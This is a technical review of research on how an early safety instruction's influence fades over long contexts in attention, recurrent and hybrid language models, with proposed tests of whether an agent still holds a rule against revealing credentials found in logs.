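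When Xiang replaced coherent passages with sentences in random order, the prompt's influence faded more slowly in the deep layers of the trained Pythia models, with exponents up to 0.18 lower in the 1-billion-parameter model. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text gives a model more relevant recent material to attend to. This is another reason for testers to avoid artificial filler.

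These curves cover short distances and are not always smooth. The decline in Qwen2.5-0.5B slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, with exponents of only 0.23 to 0.57. In the first layer, Xiang traced this to attention that oscillates with distance by about 30% around the expected 1/t. Estimating the decline at 100,000 tokens requires extending the curve through five or six more doublings in distance.

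### A bound that is too loose to use

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference between the two runs. For a model with L layers, it is

difference after t tokens ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the weights. As t grows, the division by t eventually outweighs the logarithms. The prompt's effect on the next token, given the text in between, must therefore vanish in the end. Xiang calls this a no-hair theorem, after the result in physics that a black hole retains almost nothing of what fell into it. The proof assumes ordinary softmax attention and, among other conditions, that the inputs to the normalisation layers stay away from zero. It excludes recurrent layers, so it does not apply to hybrids.

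The limit is uninformative at practical lengths. For a 12-layer model after 100,000 tokens, the logarithmic factor alone is about 10^15, far larger than the 100,000 it is divided by. The constant C is also very large, because it grows exponentially with the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. In layers 1–3 of the trained Pythia-160m, that gap was typically 17 to 18. Xiang estimates that the limit becomes informative only when the text is much longer than the prompt's length multiplied by e raised to that gap. For a 50-token rule, that means more than a billion tokens.

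The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out the exponents measured in trained networks. *NoHairCache* states that the theorem limits the exponent to between 0.2 and 0.7 in most layers, but the proof contains no such range.

### Direct reading and relay

The logarithms in the formula reflect a second way a prompt can influence later tokens. In the first layer, a token can receive information about the prompt only by attending to it directly. From the second layer on, it can also attend to a later token that already carries some of that information. Xiang calls this relay. In the agent's case, a log line that carries information about the rule can pass it on to later tokens. Dilution affects relay less than direct attention, because the number of tokens carrying the information grows with the text.

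Relay explains why untrained networks forget so slowly. In untrained Pythia-160m, it accounted for 73–97% of the difference that remained at the end of the passage from the second layer upward, and it hardly declined in the deepest layers. Training weakened relay after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens, but it still made up about half of what remained in the deep layers of the finished model. In those layers, the direct part declined with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with an exponent of about 0.2. The total declined faster than either, with an exponent of about 0.6, because the two parts increasingly cancelled each other. Measuring only one part would therefore underestimate how fast the total declines.

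### Adding attention to the prompt

If dilution causes the decline, cancelling the dilution should stop it. Xiang added s × ln((q+1)/P) to the score of nearly every prompt token, where q is the position of the token whose attention is being computed, P is the number of prompt tokens, and s sets the strength. At full strength (s = 1), this multiplies each of those prompt tokens' weights by (q+1)/P before normalization. In a head whose attention is otherwise uniform, the prompt then keeps about half of the attention however long the text becomes.

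As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. The table shows the results for the trained Pythia-160m. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

| Strength | Exponent, boost on prompt | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | unchanged | 0.65 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
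| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

In the untrained network, the full boost almost eliminated forgetting, with exponents of 0.10 or less. In the trained network, tuning the boost separately for each head made the prompt's influence grow with distance instead of decline, but perplexity rose by at least 140%.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. The placebo makes it unlikely that the boost works merely by disrupting the model. However, extra attention to a prompt could also make up for a loss with another cause, so the experiment does not prove that dilution is the only cause. The untrained networks give more direct evidence, because their attention is close to uniform and their prompts fade much as calculated for uniform attention with relay.

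The boost also made the models follow instructions better. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to 94–100%. In eight-turn conversations with English-speaking users, the larger model stayed in French throughout in 78% of cases without a boost, and in 84% and 91% at two mild boost strengths. Xiang treats these differences between conversations as trends because each condition had only 32 conversations.

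A constant boost in attention to the instruction worked about as well as one that grew with the text, when both had the same average strength. This is weak evidence against simple dilution, which should require a larger correction as the distance grows. The extra attention helped, but it could help even a model that had forgotten nothing.

The side effects would bother an operator. The share of the larger model's single long answers that discussed its instruction in their second half rose from 19% to 56–69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended, because the test forced the model to keep writing. In the conversations, mentions of the instruction stayed at their normal level in later turns.

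Other researchers have also found that extra attention to instructions helps. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues proposed a correction called split-softmax to counter drift in dialogue. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multiplying the attention on instructions by a constant factor in every head matched or beat other steering methods across 15 tasks. It warns that some attention-based methods harm the output by focusing too heavily on the instruction. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports better instruction following in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

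### Why attention weights mislead

Plotting how much attention the rule receives can't replace the paired runs. The attention weights multiply value vectors, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing to the output.

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that such a head can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, called an attention sink. Trained models rely heavily on these sinks. The first token of the context often becomes one, and in the agent's case that token belongs to the system prompt. A plot could therefore show strong attention to the system prompt at 100,000 tokens even if none of that attention carries the rule.

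*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured the mismatch between attention and output in models that read images as well as text. In most of the model families it studied, sinks among the image tokens took 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the output's magnitude. In Gemma-4, similar-looking sinks had values of ordinary size and did affect the output, so attention patterns alone are not enough to tell whether a sink matters.

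In Xiang's experiments, attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only during a short period early in training. Before that period, it missed information relayed through intermediate tokens, and afterwards attention sinks dominated the weights. Attention can still be a clue, though. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed the first token of a model's reasoning while holding the later text fixed. The positions where predictions changed most also attended more to the first token.

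### What survives in freely written text

When a model writes its own continuation, traces of the prompt can also remain in the text. Xiang had two small models write freely from pairs of prompts, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a short window of words alone which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, phrasing or genre. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% by guessing. The experiment used only three scenes.

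A model that starts in French continues in French because the text so far is in French, not because its hidden state retains the language better. With the following text held fixed, the difference between an English prompt and its French translation faded about as fast as a one-word change. Some texts still switched language, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 in each scene.

The agent's rule against revealing credentials gets no such support, because nothing in a server log reflects the rule and the agent did not write the log. This is closer to Xiang's fixed passages than to free writing. The French tests may therefore overstate how well a prohibition that leaves no trace in the text would last, since each French sentence acts as a reminder.

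### Exponential and power-law fading compared

Under a power law, an instruction loses the same fraction of its remaining influence each time the distance doubles, whereas a recurrent channel with constant decay loses half in every half-life. Going from distance t₁ to t₂ leaves

(t₂/t₁)^(−α) under a power law, and 2^(−(t₂−t₁)/H) in a channel with half-life H.

The table sets the instruction's influence at 1,000 tokens to 100%. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens is five doublings, so a power law with an exponent of 0.6 reduces the influence to 2^(−3), or an eighth. In a channel with a half-life of 2,000 tokens, the additional 31,000 tokens are 15.5 half-lives, which leaves about 0.002%.

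| Distance (tokens) | Power law, exponent 0.6 | Power law, exponent 1 | Channel, half-life 2,000 | Channel, half-life 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 66% | 50% | 71% | 99% |
| 8,000 | 29% | 12.5% | 9% | 95% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 3% | 0.002% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 1% | almost nothing | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 0.1% | almost nothing | 0.1% |

A recurrent channel with a half-life of 100,000 tokens retains more of an instruction than the 0.6 power law does until about 550,000 tokens. A recurrent layer that mixes many decay rates can also follow a power law up to its longest timescale. The sharp contrast at 32,000 tokens therefore depends on choosing a single channel with a short half-life.

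The columns also describe different things. The exponent of 0.6 comes from hidden states in complete networks, at distances up to 2,048 tokens. The recurrent columns are calculations for one channel and exclude anything later layers might do. A fair comparison of the architectures would require running Xiang's paired prompts through matched recurrent and attention models.

The power law is also uncertain for attention models, even over short distances. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured a prompt's effect on the output instead of the hidden state. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 1,089 poems, then computed the probability it assigned to the same words when the prompt instead asked it to rate the poem. The effect of changing the prompt shrank over the first 100 tokens. Assuming that each new token removes a constant fraction of the prompt's influence,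 they fitted an exponential that has a half-life of about 84 tokens and levels off near zero. Between the 10th and the 100th token, their curve falls to about half its value, whereas a power law with exponent 0.6 would fall to a quarter. In two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, changing the prompt still had a larger effect at the end of the poem than merely rewording it.

*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) treats both kinds of fading as failures of selection, in which an attention layer spreads its attention too widely or a Mamba layer fails to hold its gates open across the intervening text. A model that selects the rule and preserves it could avoid both, at least for a while.

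### From signal to behaviour

When a rule's signal falls to an eighth of its original strength, the agent's rate of obedience need not fall by the same factor. Suppose that a softmax over two scores gives the agent's probabilities of refusing and complying, that the user's request adds 2 to the score for complying, and that the rule originally adds 8 to the score for refusing. The agent then refuses 99.8% of the time. When the rule's contribution falls to an eighth, or 1, the agent refuses only 27% of the time. If the rule had started at 40, an eighth would be 5, and the agent would still refuse 95% of the time. The same fading can therefore be almost invisible in one model and disastrous in another, depending on how far the rule originally outweighed the request.

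The fading that Xiang measured also happens while the model reads text unrelated to the prompt. A request for passwords, however, may produce queries that match the rule and bring attention back to it. Attention models can recover distant text when a question depends on it. In Wang and colleagues' retrieval test, Mistral-7B, an attention model, did about equally well at every position, unlike Codestral-Mamba. *Beyond the Opening* found that the first token's effect on later predictions came in occasional peaks, some more than 50 tokens later, so an average over all positions could miss the moment when the rule matters.

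Behaviour can also get worse when the signal is intact. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew longer. It fell by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question, so dilution by intervening text could not explain the loss. If the agent breaks its rule after 100,000 tokens of logs, a tester should therefore check whether it still does so when the rule is moved to after the logs, right before the request.

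## Testing whether the recurrent state still holds the instruction

Calculations from the gates show how much of a stored rule could remain, but not whether the layers stored it well. To find out, a tester has to examine the state itself: give the agent its rule, let it read the logs, save a copy of the state, and try to recover the rule from that copy. Each test can start from a fresh copy, as in Park and Yang's work, where each model read a document once and then answered each question from a separate copy of the resulting state.

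The tester also needs to run the model on the same logs without the rule. In a purely recurrent model, the rule can affect the answer only through the state, so if the probability of a refusal differs between the two runs, the state must still carry some effect of the rule. In a hybrid, the tester must first clear the attention cache, because the cache alone can supply the answer. When *DASC* (2026) cleared the cache in two hybrids, retrieval of a planted fact fell to zero, while clearing the recurrent state changed retrieval by at most one point.

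| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rule | The model can retrieve the rule, or guess it | The state lost the rule, or the question did not retrieve it |
| Train a decoder on the state | The state contains information about the rule | The information is gone, or this decoder cannot read it |
| Transplant part of the state into another run | That part is enough to carry the rule's effect | The effect is gone, or it also needs other parts |

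### Asking for the rule

A correct answer is evidence that the state still holds the instruction only if the model could not have guessed it. Park and Yang measured guessing in RWKV-7 by showing it a person's name without the document containing their email address. Among 16 addresses built from the same name, the model gave the right one a probability of about 35%, compared with 6% by chance. An agent asked what it was told about credentials could also guess that it should not reveal them. Adding an arbitrary detail to the rule, such as a set phrase to use when refusing, makes guessing harder.

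A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the state may still hold something that the question failed to retrieve. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained four recurrent designs and an attention model, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same data. In one test, they replaced the answer in a document with a different one, so that knowledge from training could not help. The recurrent model with Kimi Delta Attention gave the replacement answer in 14% of cases when asked the original question, and in 60% when the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document. The attention model's rate rose from 16% to 74%.

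If the agent can't answer an open question about its rule, the tester should supply the rule's opening words, "Never reveal", and compare the probability the model gives to "credentials" with its probability in the run without the rule.

Testing for exact wording also reveals a difference between architectures. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare words whose second appearance came at least 512 tokens after the first. When the preceding word was the same both times, the attention model gave the right word about 1.7 to 2.3 times the probability that the recurrent models did, but when the preceding word was different, the ratio was at most about 1.2. A tester who asks only open questions could miss most of the gap between two matched models.

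The distance at which a model appears to forget an instruction can also depend on how it has to answer. In Park and Yang's controls, RWKV-7 failed at the shortest distance when it had to answer freely, at a longer one when the tester supplied the start of the answer, and at the longest when it was scored on a choice among 16 options. A reported distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also states the answer format.

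### Decoding the state

A decoder reads the state directly, so it can find a rule that doesn't appear in the model's output. The usual decoder is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. To look for the agent's rule, a tester would collect states from many runs with and without the rule, train the probe on some of those states to tell the two groups apart, and test it on the rest.

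In the phonebook experiments, Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell which of 20 professions a Mamba-2 model had read. One layer's state had 1,048,576 numbers, so each probe had about 21 million weights. With only 12,000 training prompts, a probe that large could memorise its examples. The team therefore put all the states from any one prompt in either the training set or the test set. They also treated the probes' accuracy as only a correlation, since a model may never use information that a probe can extract.

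A probe that separates runs with the rule from runs without it might detect only the word "credentials". A stricter test would compare "never reveal credentials, always reveal hostnames" with "always reveal credentials, never reveal hostnames". Both contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only if the state preserves whether "never" applies to credentials or hostnames.

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* goes further by trying to reconstruct the whole text from the state. An unmodified Mamba model read a passage of 4 to 256 tokens, and a second Mamba model, the decoder, tried to reproduce the passage from the first model's final state. The team trained a separate decoder for each passage length, using models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the overlap score between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6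 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256.

Some kinds of content were lost more often than others. In news text, reconstructions from the smallest model left out 51% of numbers and 36% of the words in organisation names, compared with 23% and 12% for the largest model. Passages made entirely of random numbers were almost unrecoverable from the smallest model at 256 tokens, with a score of 0.5. When the passage was a single word repeated, the decoder usually recovered the word but consistently got the number of repetitions right only when there were four.

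Rarity in training may explain part of this. In a sample of the training data, each distinct number appeared about 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner (a word such as "the") appeared about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. Passages that the model predicted less accurately also lost more.

These results suggest that the specific details in a safety rule are most at risk. "Never open port 8443 to Acme" would be more vulnerable than "never reveal credentials" because it depends on a number and an organisation's name. The fifty tokens that the smallest model's reconstructions omitted most often were mainly numbers, single letters and common words such as "however" and "either". The list did not include "not" or "never", but it excluded any token that appeared fewer than 100 times.

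The study was limited to passages of at most 256 tokens, and the paper acknowledges that some omissions may be decoder errors instead of gaps in the state. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of position, which matters most for a system prompt. The text reports that the reconstructions omitted early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the caption to the chart of errors by position says later positions had more errors.

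Some methods read the state without training a decoder on labelled examples. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied small models trained only to recall key–value pairs. Their raw states looked meaningless, but projecting them onto the vocabulary revealed the stored pairs. For general language models, *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured how small changes in the state affect the final layer's output, averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts, and used the average to translate a state into a ranked list of words.

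In one test, Mamba-2 had to complete a sentence with the northern neighbour of the US state that has the Space Needle. Seattle, which does not appear in the prompt, ranked first in one layer's recurrent state from the word "Needle" to the end. In the hidden states for individual tokens, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 partway through and returned at the end. A tester who probed only the hidden states in the middle of the text would have concluded that the model had lost Seattle.

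The same method also missed information that the model could use. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, Mamba-2 correctly answered 5, the month's number, but "May" never ranked in the top 100 for any layer's state. After Mamba-2 read lists of up to 80 words, an average of 6.7 earlier words ranked in the method's top five for at least one layer's state. Another method, applied to the same states, found 18.6. These counts depend on the method used and do not measure the model's total memory.

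Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* how easy it is to probe the wrong place. They probed the last token's hidden state in models trained on the same dataset. As the context grew from 300 to 2,000 tokens, probe accuracy in the final layer fell from 96% to 61% for Pythia, an attention model, and from 93% to 42% for Mamba. They attribute the decline to limited capacity.

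However, longer contexts also contained more documents or key–value pairs to choose from, which made the task harder. Neither model keeps its main memory in that hidden state. For Mamba-2 at 2,000 tokens, the best layer scored about 21 points higher than the last layer. A tester should therefore probe the recurrent state itself, in every layer.

### Telling a model what will matter

Besides remaining in the state, a safety instruction may have to change how the model handles the text that follows. Park and Yang tested a simple version of this with a task they call cued key–value recall. The model first receives a cue about what the tester will ask, then a list of short fictional biographies with details such as birthplace, phone number and email address, then a question about one person.

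A cue might name the person the question will be about, or it might give that person's initials, their birth decade or the kind of detail the question will ask for. Some cues are negative and state that the tester will not ask about someone, so the model need not remember that person. Park and Yang defined the cue effect as recall with the cue minus recall without it, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

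The tests covered 15 pretrained models. Seven were versions of RWKV-7, with 0.4 to 13.3 billion parameters. Four were other recurrent models: Gated DeltaNet, DeltaNet (a version without the forgetting gate), gated linear attention, and RetNet, an earlier design with fixed decay rates. The rest were two hybrids and two Pythia attention models.

Most models hardly responded to the cue. With 16 biographies, or about 1,300 tokens, the cue changed accuracy by no more than a few points for every model with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters outside the RWKV-7 family. These models answered only 5–10% of questions correctly without a cue, so they had room to improve. With one to eight biographies, where they remembered more, the cue helped by at most about 13 points.

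RWKV-7 was the only design that reliably used the cue. In its newest series, naming the right person raised recall by up to 18 points in the 2.9-billion-parameter model, 42 points in the 7.2-billion model and 52 points in the 13.3-billion model. The largest gains came with lists of 64 or 128 biographies. In older RWKV-7 models, the gains peaked at 11 to 24 points on much shorter lists, so the benefit may not grow with model size outside the newest series.

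The largest model seemed to match words without using their meaning. A's full name improved recall of A, and so did an exact value from another part of A's record, by up to 30 points. Initials, the birth decade and the kind of detail did not help. Telling the model to remember A raised recall of A by 46 points, but telling it to ignore A also raised recall, by 35 points. Cues about another person had no effect.

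Park and Yang then fine-tuned models on 12,000 of these exercises, always with truthful cues. Fine-tuning raised recall at 256 biographies (about 20,000 tokens) from 8% to 97% for a 2.9-billion-parameter RWKV-7 given the right name. Its recall without a cue rose from 13% to 84% at 64 biographies. Gated DeltaNet improved mostly when cued, reaching 84–93% on lists of up to 256 biographies, while its uncued recall stayed at 12–17%. Gated linear attention and RetNet learned little.

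Fine-tuning only partly fixed the problem with negation. At 128 biographies, telling the model to ignore A still raised recall of A by 58 points in Gated DeltaNet, 42 in DeltaNet and 9 in the smaller RWKV-7. In the 13.3-billion-parameter RWKV-7, the instruction no longer raised recall. The training included truthful negative cues, but the question that followed them was always about someone else. Keeping the ignored record would not have hurt the model's answers unless the state was short of room, so this training did little to teach it what "ignore" means.

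These tests measured the models' answers but not what the models wrote to their states. Park and Yang note that the fine-tuned models might store the records no differently and use the cue only when the question arrives. They suggest that ordinary pretraining does not teach this kind of selective storage because text rarely contains a cue about what someone will ask later. When text refers back to something, it usually repeats the exact name.

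### Where a trained model keeps the cue

To test whether the architecture can store information selectively, Park and Yang trained small models from scratch on random keys and values. Each text began with up to ten keys as cues, followed by the list of key–value pairs, and ended with requests for ten values. With lists of 1,024 pairs, a four-layer RWKV-7 with 16,384 numbers in its state recalled 95% of the cued values but only 7.5% of the uncued ones. An attention model recalled values whether or not they were cued.

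RWKV-7 relied on the cue only when its state was too small to hold the whole list. With 128 pairs, the cue raised accuracy by 77 points in the narrowest model, which had the smallest state, and by almost nothing in the widest, which had the largest. When Park and Yang trained the widest model on lists of up to 512 pairs, the cue raised accuracy by at most 4 points at any length. When they trained it on lists of up to 1,024 pairs, the cue raised accuracy by as much as 79 points. A model with ample memory for its training texts may therefore never learn to prioritize what an instruction names, and so be unable to do this on longer texts.

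The other designs were less reliable. With a state of the same size, Gated DeltaNet learned to use the cue consistently only if it started from a model trained on shorter lists, or if it trained for three times as long. DeltaNet learned to use it in two of three runs.

To locate the cue, Park and Yang ran the four-layer model with and without it, then copied part of the first run's state into the second. Copying one layer's state at a time shows which layers carry the cue's effect. Copying the entire state would reveal little in a purely recurrent model, because the second run would continue as the first did.

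Copying only the first layer's state from a run with the cue into a run without it, just after the cue's position, fully restored cued recall. Copying the state of any of the other three layers had no effect, and neither did copying a first-layer state that held a different key. A run with the cue lost the cue's benefit when its first-layer state was replaced with one from a run without the cue. The first layer stored the cue, and the layers above used it to select which values to keep.

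Copying the states of all four layers after the list still transferred the benefit, but no single layer was enough, and copying only the first layer produced no correct answers in 128 attempts. By then the layers above it held the values. The first layer was still necessary, because replacing its state with the uncued version reduced recall to 7%. A tester who transplanted single layers only after the list could wrongly conclude that none of them carried the instruction.

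Copying the slowly decaying half of the state transferred most of the cue's benefit, while copying the fast half did not. This fits the earlier point that a few channels with long half-lives may determine whether an opening instruction survives. In a second experiment, a linear probe could identify which keys the cue had named from each layer's state. Adding the probe's direction to the first layer's output did not improve recall in a run without the cue, so the information the probe detected was not enough to reproduce the cue's effect.

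### From recall to rules

The model could apply a rule against revealing credentials while reading the logs, by marking each password as secret. Or it could keep the rule and apply it only when the user asks for the lines.

The cued recall results make the first way doubtful in pretrained models. A log line such as "root:hunter2" contains a credential but not the word "credentials", so a model that responds only to exact words would treat it like any other line. Naming the root account in the rule might create a match, but Park and Yang observed better recall of whatever the cue named. If that carries over, the rule could help the model remember the password without marking it as forbidden.

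Yarden and colleagues found a likely reason why such instructions have so little influence on storage in Mamba-2. A gate can favour an important token only if the layer's input already shows that the token is important. Probes could tell the right phonebook entry from the others after one or two layers when a one-word flag stood beside it, but this took nearly 10 layers when the only clue was the name at the start. In the second case, the gates reflected the difference only several layers later, after the model had passed some of the layers whose writes mattered most.

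To confirm the cause, the researchers copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the run with the flag into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the flagged run, and copying in the other direction removed the flag's benefit. An operator could use the same idea by having ordinary software label each suspected password in the logs before the agent reads them. A label beside the password should affect the gates more readily than a rule given 100,000 tokens earlier, but no experiment here tested whether it makes an agent keep the password secret.

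The second way, consulting the rule when the request arrives, may still work. Park and Yang did not ask their models to repeat the cue, and a model that gained nothing from being told to remember A might still have been able to name A. Their results therefore show that most of the pretrained models make little use of an early instruction in this task, but do not show that the models lose it.

The negative cue said that the tester would not ask about A, and then the tester did. The cue didn't forbid the model to talk about A, so answering correctly didn't violate an instruction. But a model that acted on the cue's meaning should have remembered A no better than without the cue, and its recall rose by 35 points. Mentioning A's name apparently affected recall much more than the word "not" did.

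Wang and Reid found something similar when they compared instructions to focus on a concept with instructions to suppress it. In Mamba-2's state, the concept appeared among the top five words in 15% of cases under "focus", 17% under "suppress" and 20% in the control condition. For the much larger attention model Qwen3.6-27B, they cite 38%, 7% and 7% from an earlier study of its hidden states. But Pythia, an attention model about as small as Mamba-2, also showed no difference between "focus" and "suppress", so Mamba-2's result may be due to its size or training rather than recurrence.

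A prohibition could leave the forbidden item prominent in the recurrent state while the "never" is lost. To check for this, a tester can compare "never reveal the root password" with a version that permits revealing it and a version that doesn't mention it. If the state holds the password equally well after the first two, and better than after the third, the model has responded to the mention of the password rather than to the prohibition. Only a test of behaviour can show whether the model then reveals the password.

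### Earlier work on copying, forgetting and rereading

Researchers at first treated forgetting in recurrent models mainly as a problem of capacity. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues established an upper limit on the length of text that Mamba can copy exactly, as the auto-encoder study recounts. The reason is simple counting. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values, so a model can copy every possible text of n tokens from a vocabulary of V only if

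n log₂ V ≤ b

This limit is very high for a large model. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 hold about 47 million numbers. At 16 bits per number and 18 bits per token, the formula allows about 42 million tokens. Trained models store information much less efficiently, but Lindqvist and Orvieto found that they can still store a lot. In their small models, a layer learned to retrieve about one key-value pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in its state. From this they predicted that a layer of the size used in their language models, which holds about 130,000 numbers, could retrieve 3,600 pairs. A DeltaNet layer of that size, trained on 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens, retrieved 3,442.

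A 50-token rule would need only a small part of that capacity, so what the model learns in training is the more important limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that standard training did not reliably teach a recurrent language model to copy from its context, while a comparable attention model learned to do so. After fine-tuning on copying, the recurrent model reproduced long passages accurately.

Ordinary text provides little practice at recall, since only 1.7% of tokens in their sample completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the same context. In the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant text. This closed the gap with the standard attention model in long-distance recall without changing the size of the state, though general language modelling became slightly worse.

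Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied how the order of a prompt affects what a recurrent model must store. If the question comes after a document, the model must store every fact the question might concern, whereas one fact is enough if the question comes first. They formalized this with the task of finding the elements that two lists share. A model that reads each list once must store the first list to compare it with the second, so the memory it needs depends on the first list's length. Reading both lists twice reduces the memory needed to roughly the length of the shorter list, regardless of which list comes first.

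Repeating the document and question before asking for an answer raised accuracy by 11 points, averaged over 16 recurrent models and six tasks. However, an attention model with 1.3 billion parameters gained about as much, from 47.8% to 57.8%, so overcoming limited memory cannot be the only reason repetition helps. The original prompts were also at most about 1,000 tokens long.

In theory, the agent's prompt is already in the best order, with a short rule before a long log. But the phonebook and biography experiments show that trained models often fail to benefit from this order. Repeating the whole prompt would let the agent reread the logs after seeing the request. As with any reminder, though, we still couldn't tell whether the first copy of the rule had faded.

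Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring obedience in *ProSG*. They described "prompt forgetting" in RWKV-4, an early RWKV model whose decay rates did not depend on the text. For example, when asked to write a story about a student and end with a summary, the model wrote the story but left out the summary. ChatGPT judged the outputs, giving one point only if an output followed every part of the prompt. A version with 0.4 billion parameters scored 0.534. Fine-tuning on prompts with several instructions raised this to 0.698. Their method, which uses the state after the prompt to temporarily change the model's weights, raised it to 0.761. GPT-2, an attention model of the same size fine-tuned on the same prompts, scored 0.893.

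Those scores don't establish that the instruction faded. Luo and colleagues counted any failure to follow the prompt as forgetting, and they did not vary the distance between the instruction and the point where the model had to obey it. The two models also had different pretraining. RWKV-4 might have left out the summary even if the instruction had come just before the end of the story.

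## Finding which layers of a hybrid model carry the instruction

In a hybrid model, a rule can influence the answer through the recurrent state, where it can decay or be overwritten, or through attention, where it can be diluted. An operator who knows which route the credentials rule depends on knows which of these problems to worry about.

Researchers usually identify which layers carry the instruction by ablation, which means disabling only one kind of layer and seeing which ability the model loses. They also use two less disruptive variants.

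| Intervention | What the tester does | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Sets the output of some layers or heads to zero, or skips them | The model needed something those parts compute, which may not be memory |
| Cutting one memory | Keeps every layer running, but stops either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information past a boundary, such as the start of the question | The answer needed what that memory carried |
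| Substitution | Replaces part of one run's memory or activations with the same part from another run | That part is enough to change the answer |

### Why removal can mislead

Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so removing one changes the input to all the later ones. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed either all 18 recurrent layers or all six attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 48% to 20% without the recurrent layers and to 21% without the attention layers. To measure how much of the damage came from the general disruption of removing layers, they also removed 18 or six layers at random. This did just as much harm, so the scores can't show what either kind of layer contributes.

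Removing the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing the recurrent layers raised it to 268,337. But the recurrent group is three times as large and includes the model's first layer, which has a large effect on perplexity. Five random sets of six layers were also removed, one set at a time. The set that included the first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350.

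Zeng and colleagues tested recall of dictionary entries and found that the later layers needed their input in a familiar form but did not need the first recurrent layers' memory. Removing the first layer alone cut recall to 5% or less, with every attention layer intact. But accuracy was 100% when the team replaced the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B with a fixed linear function, which was applied to each token separately and so carried nothing from one token to the next. The drop in recall after removing the first layer therefore does not show that the dictionary was stored in that layer's state.

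Removal tests can also miss a part that matters. As described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B still answered correctly without the recurrent block just before its main retrieving attention layer. But when Zeng and colleagues replaced that block's output at the final token with its output from a prompt that asked about a different dictionary entry, the model gave the other entry's value in 99% of cases. Replacing the output of any single layer in the block never changed the answer, so someone testing one layer at a time might find nothing.

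General damage is especially misleading when the rule is a prohibition. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed all attention from RecurrentGemma-2B, including while it read the prompt. The model then answered one question about San Francisco by repeating "I am a programmer". An agent in that condition would not reveal any passwords, so a tester who only counted leaks would score it as perfectly obedient. The tester therefore also has to run the damaged model without the rule and check that it still pastes the password.

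### Attention and exact recall

Michalak and Abreu studied three hybrids: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a collection of essays and asked each model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They used 100 prompts of at most 4,096 tokens. In the main experiment, they disabled attention heads only while the model wrote its answer, not while it read the prompt. Disabling all the heads reduced retrieval to 0% in all three models. Repeating the context and question, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore it.

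The models needed only a few of their attention heads. With about 15% of its heads, Jamba still found the sentence almost every time and scored only six points below normal on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With no attention, it scored about 42 points below normal on MMLU.

A narrower intervention gives better evidence that the fault was in retrieval rather than in the model as a whole. Michalak and Abreu hid only the planted sentence from attention while the smaller RecurrentGemma answered, and accuracy fell from 50% to 4%. When they instead hid everything except the planted sentence, accuracy rose to 86%, as expected if the other text had been diluting it.

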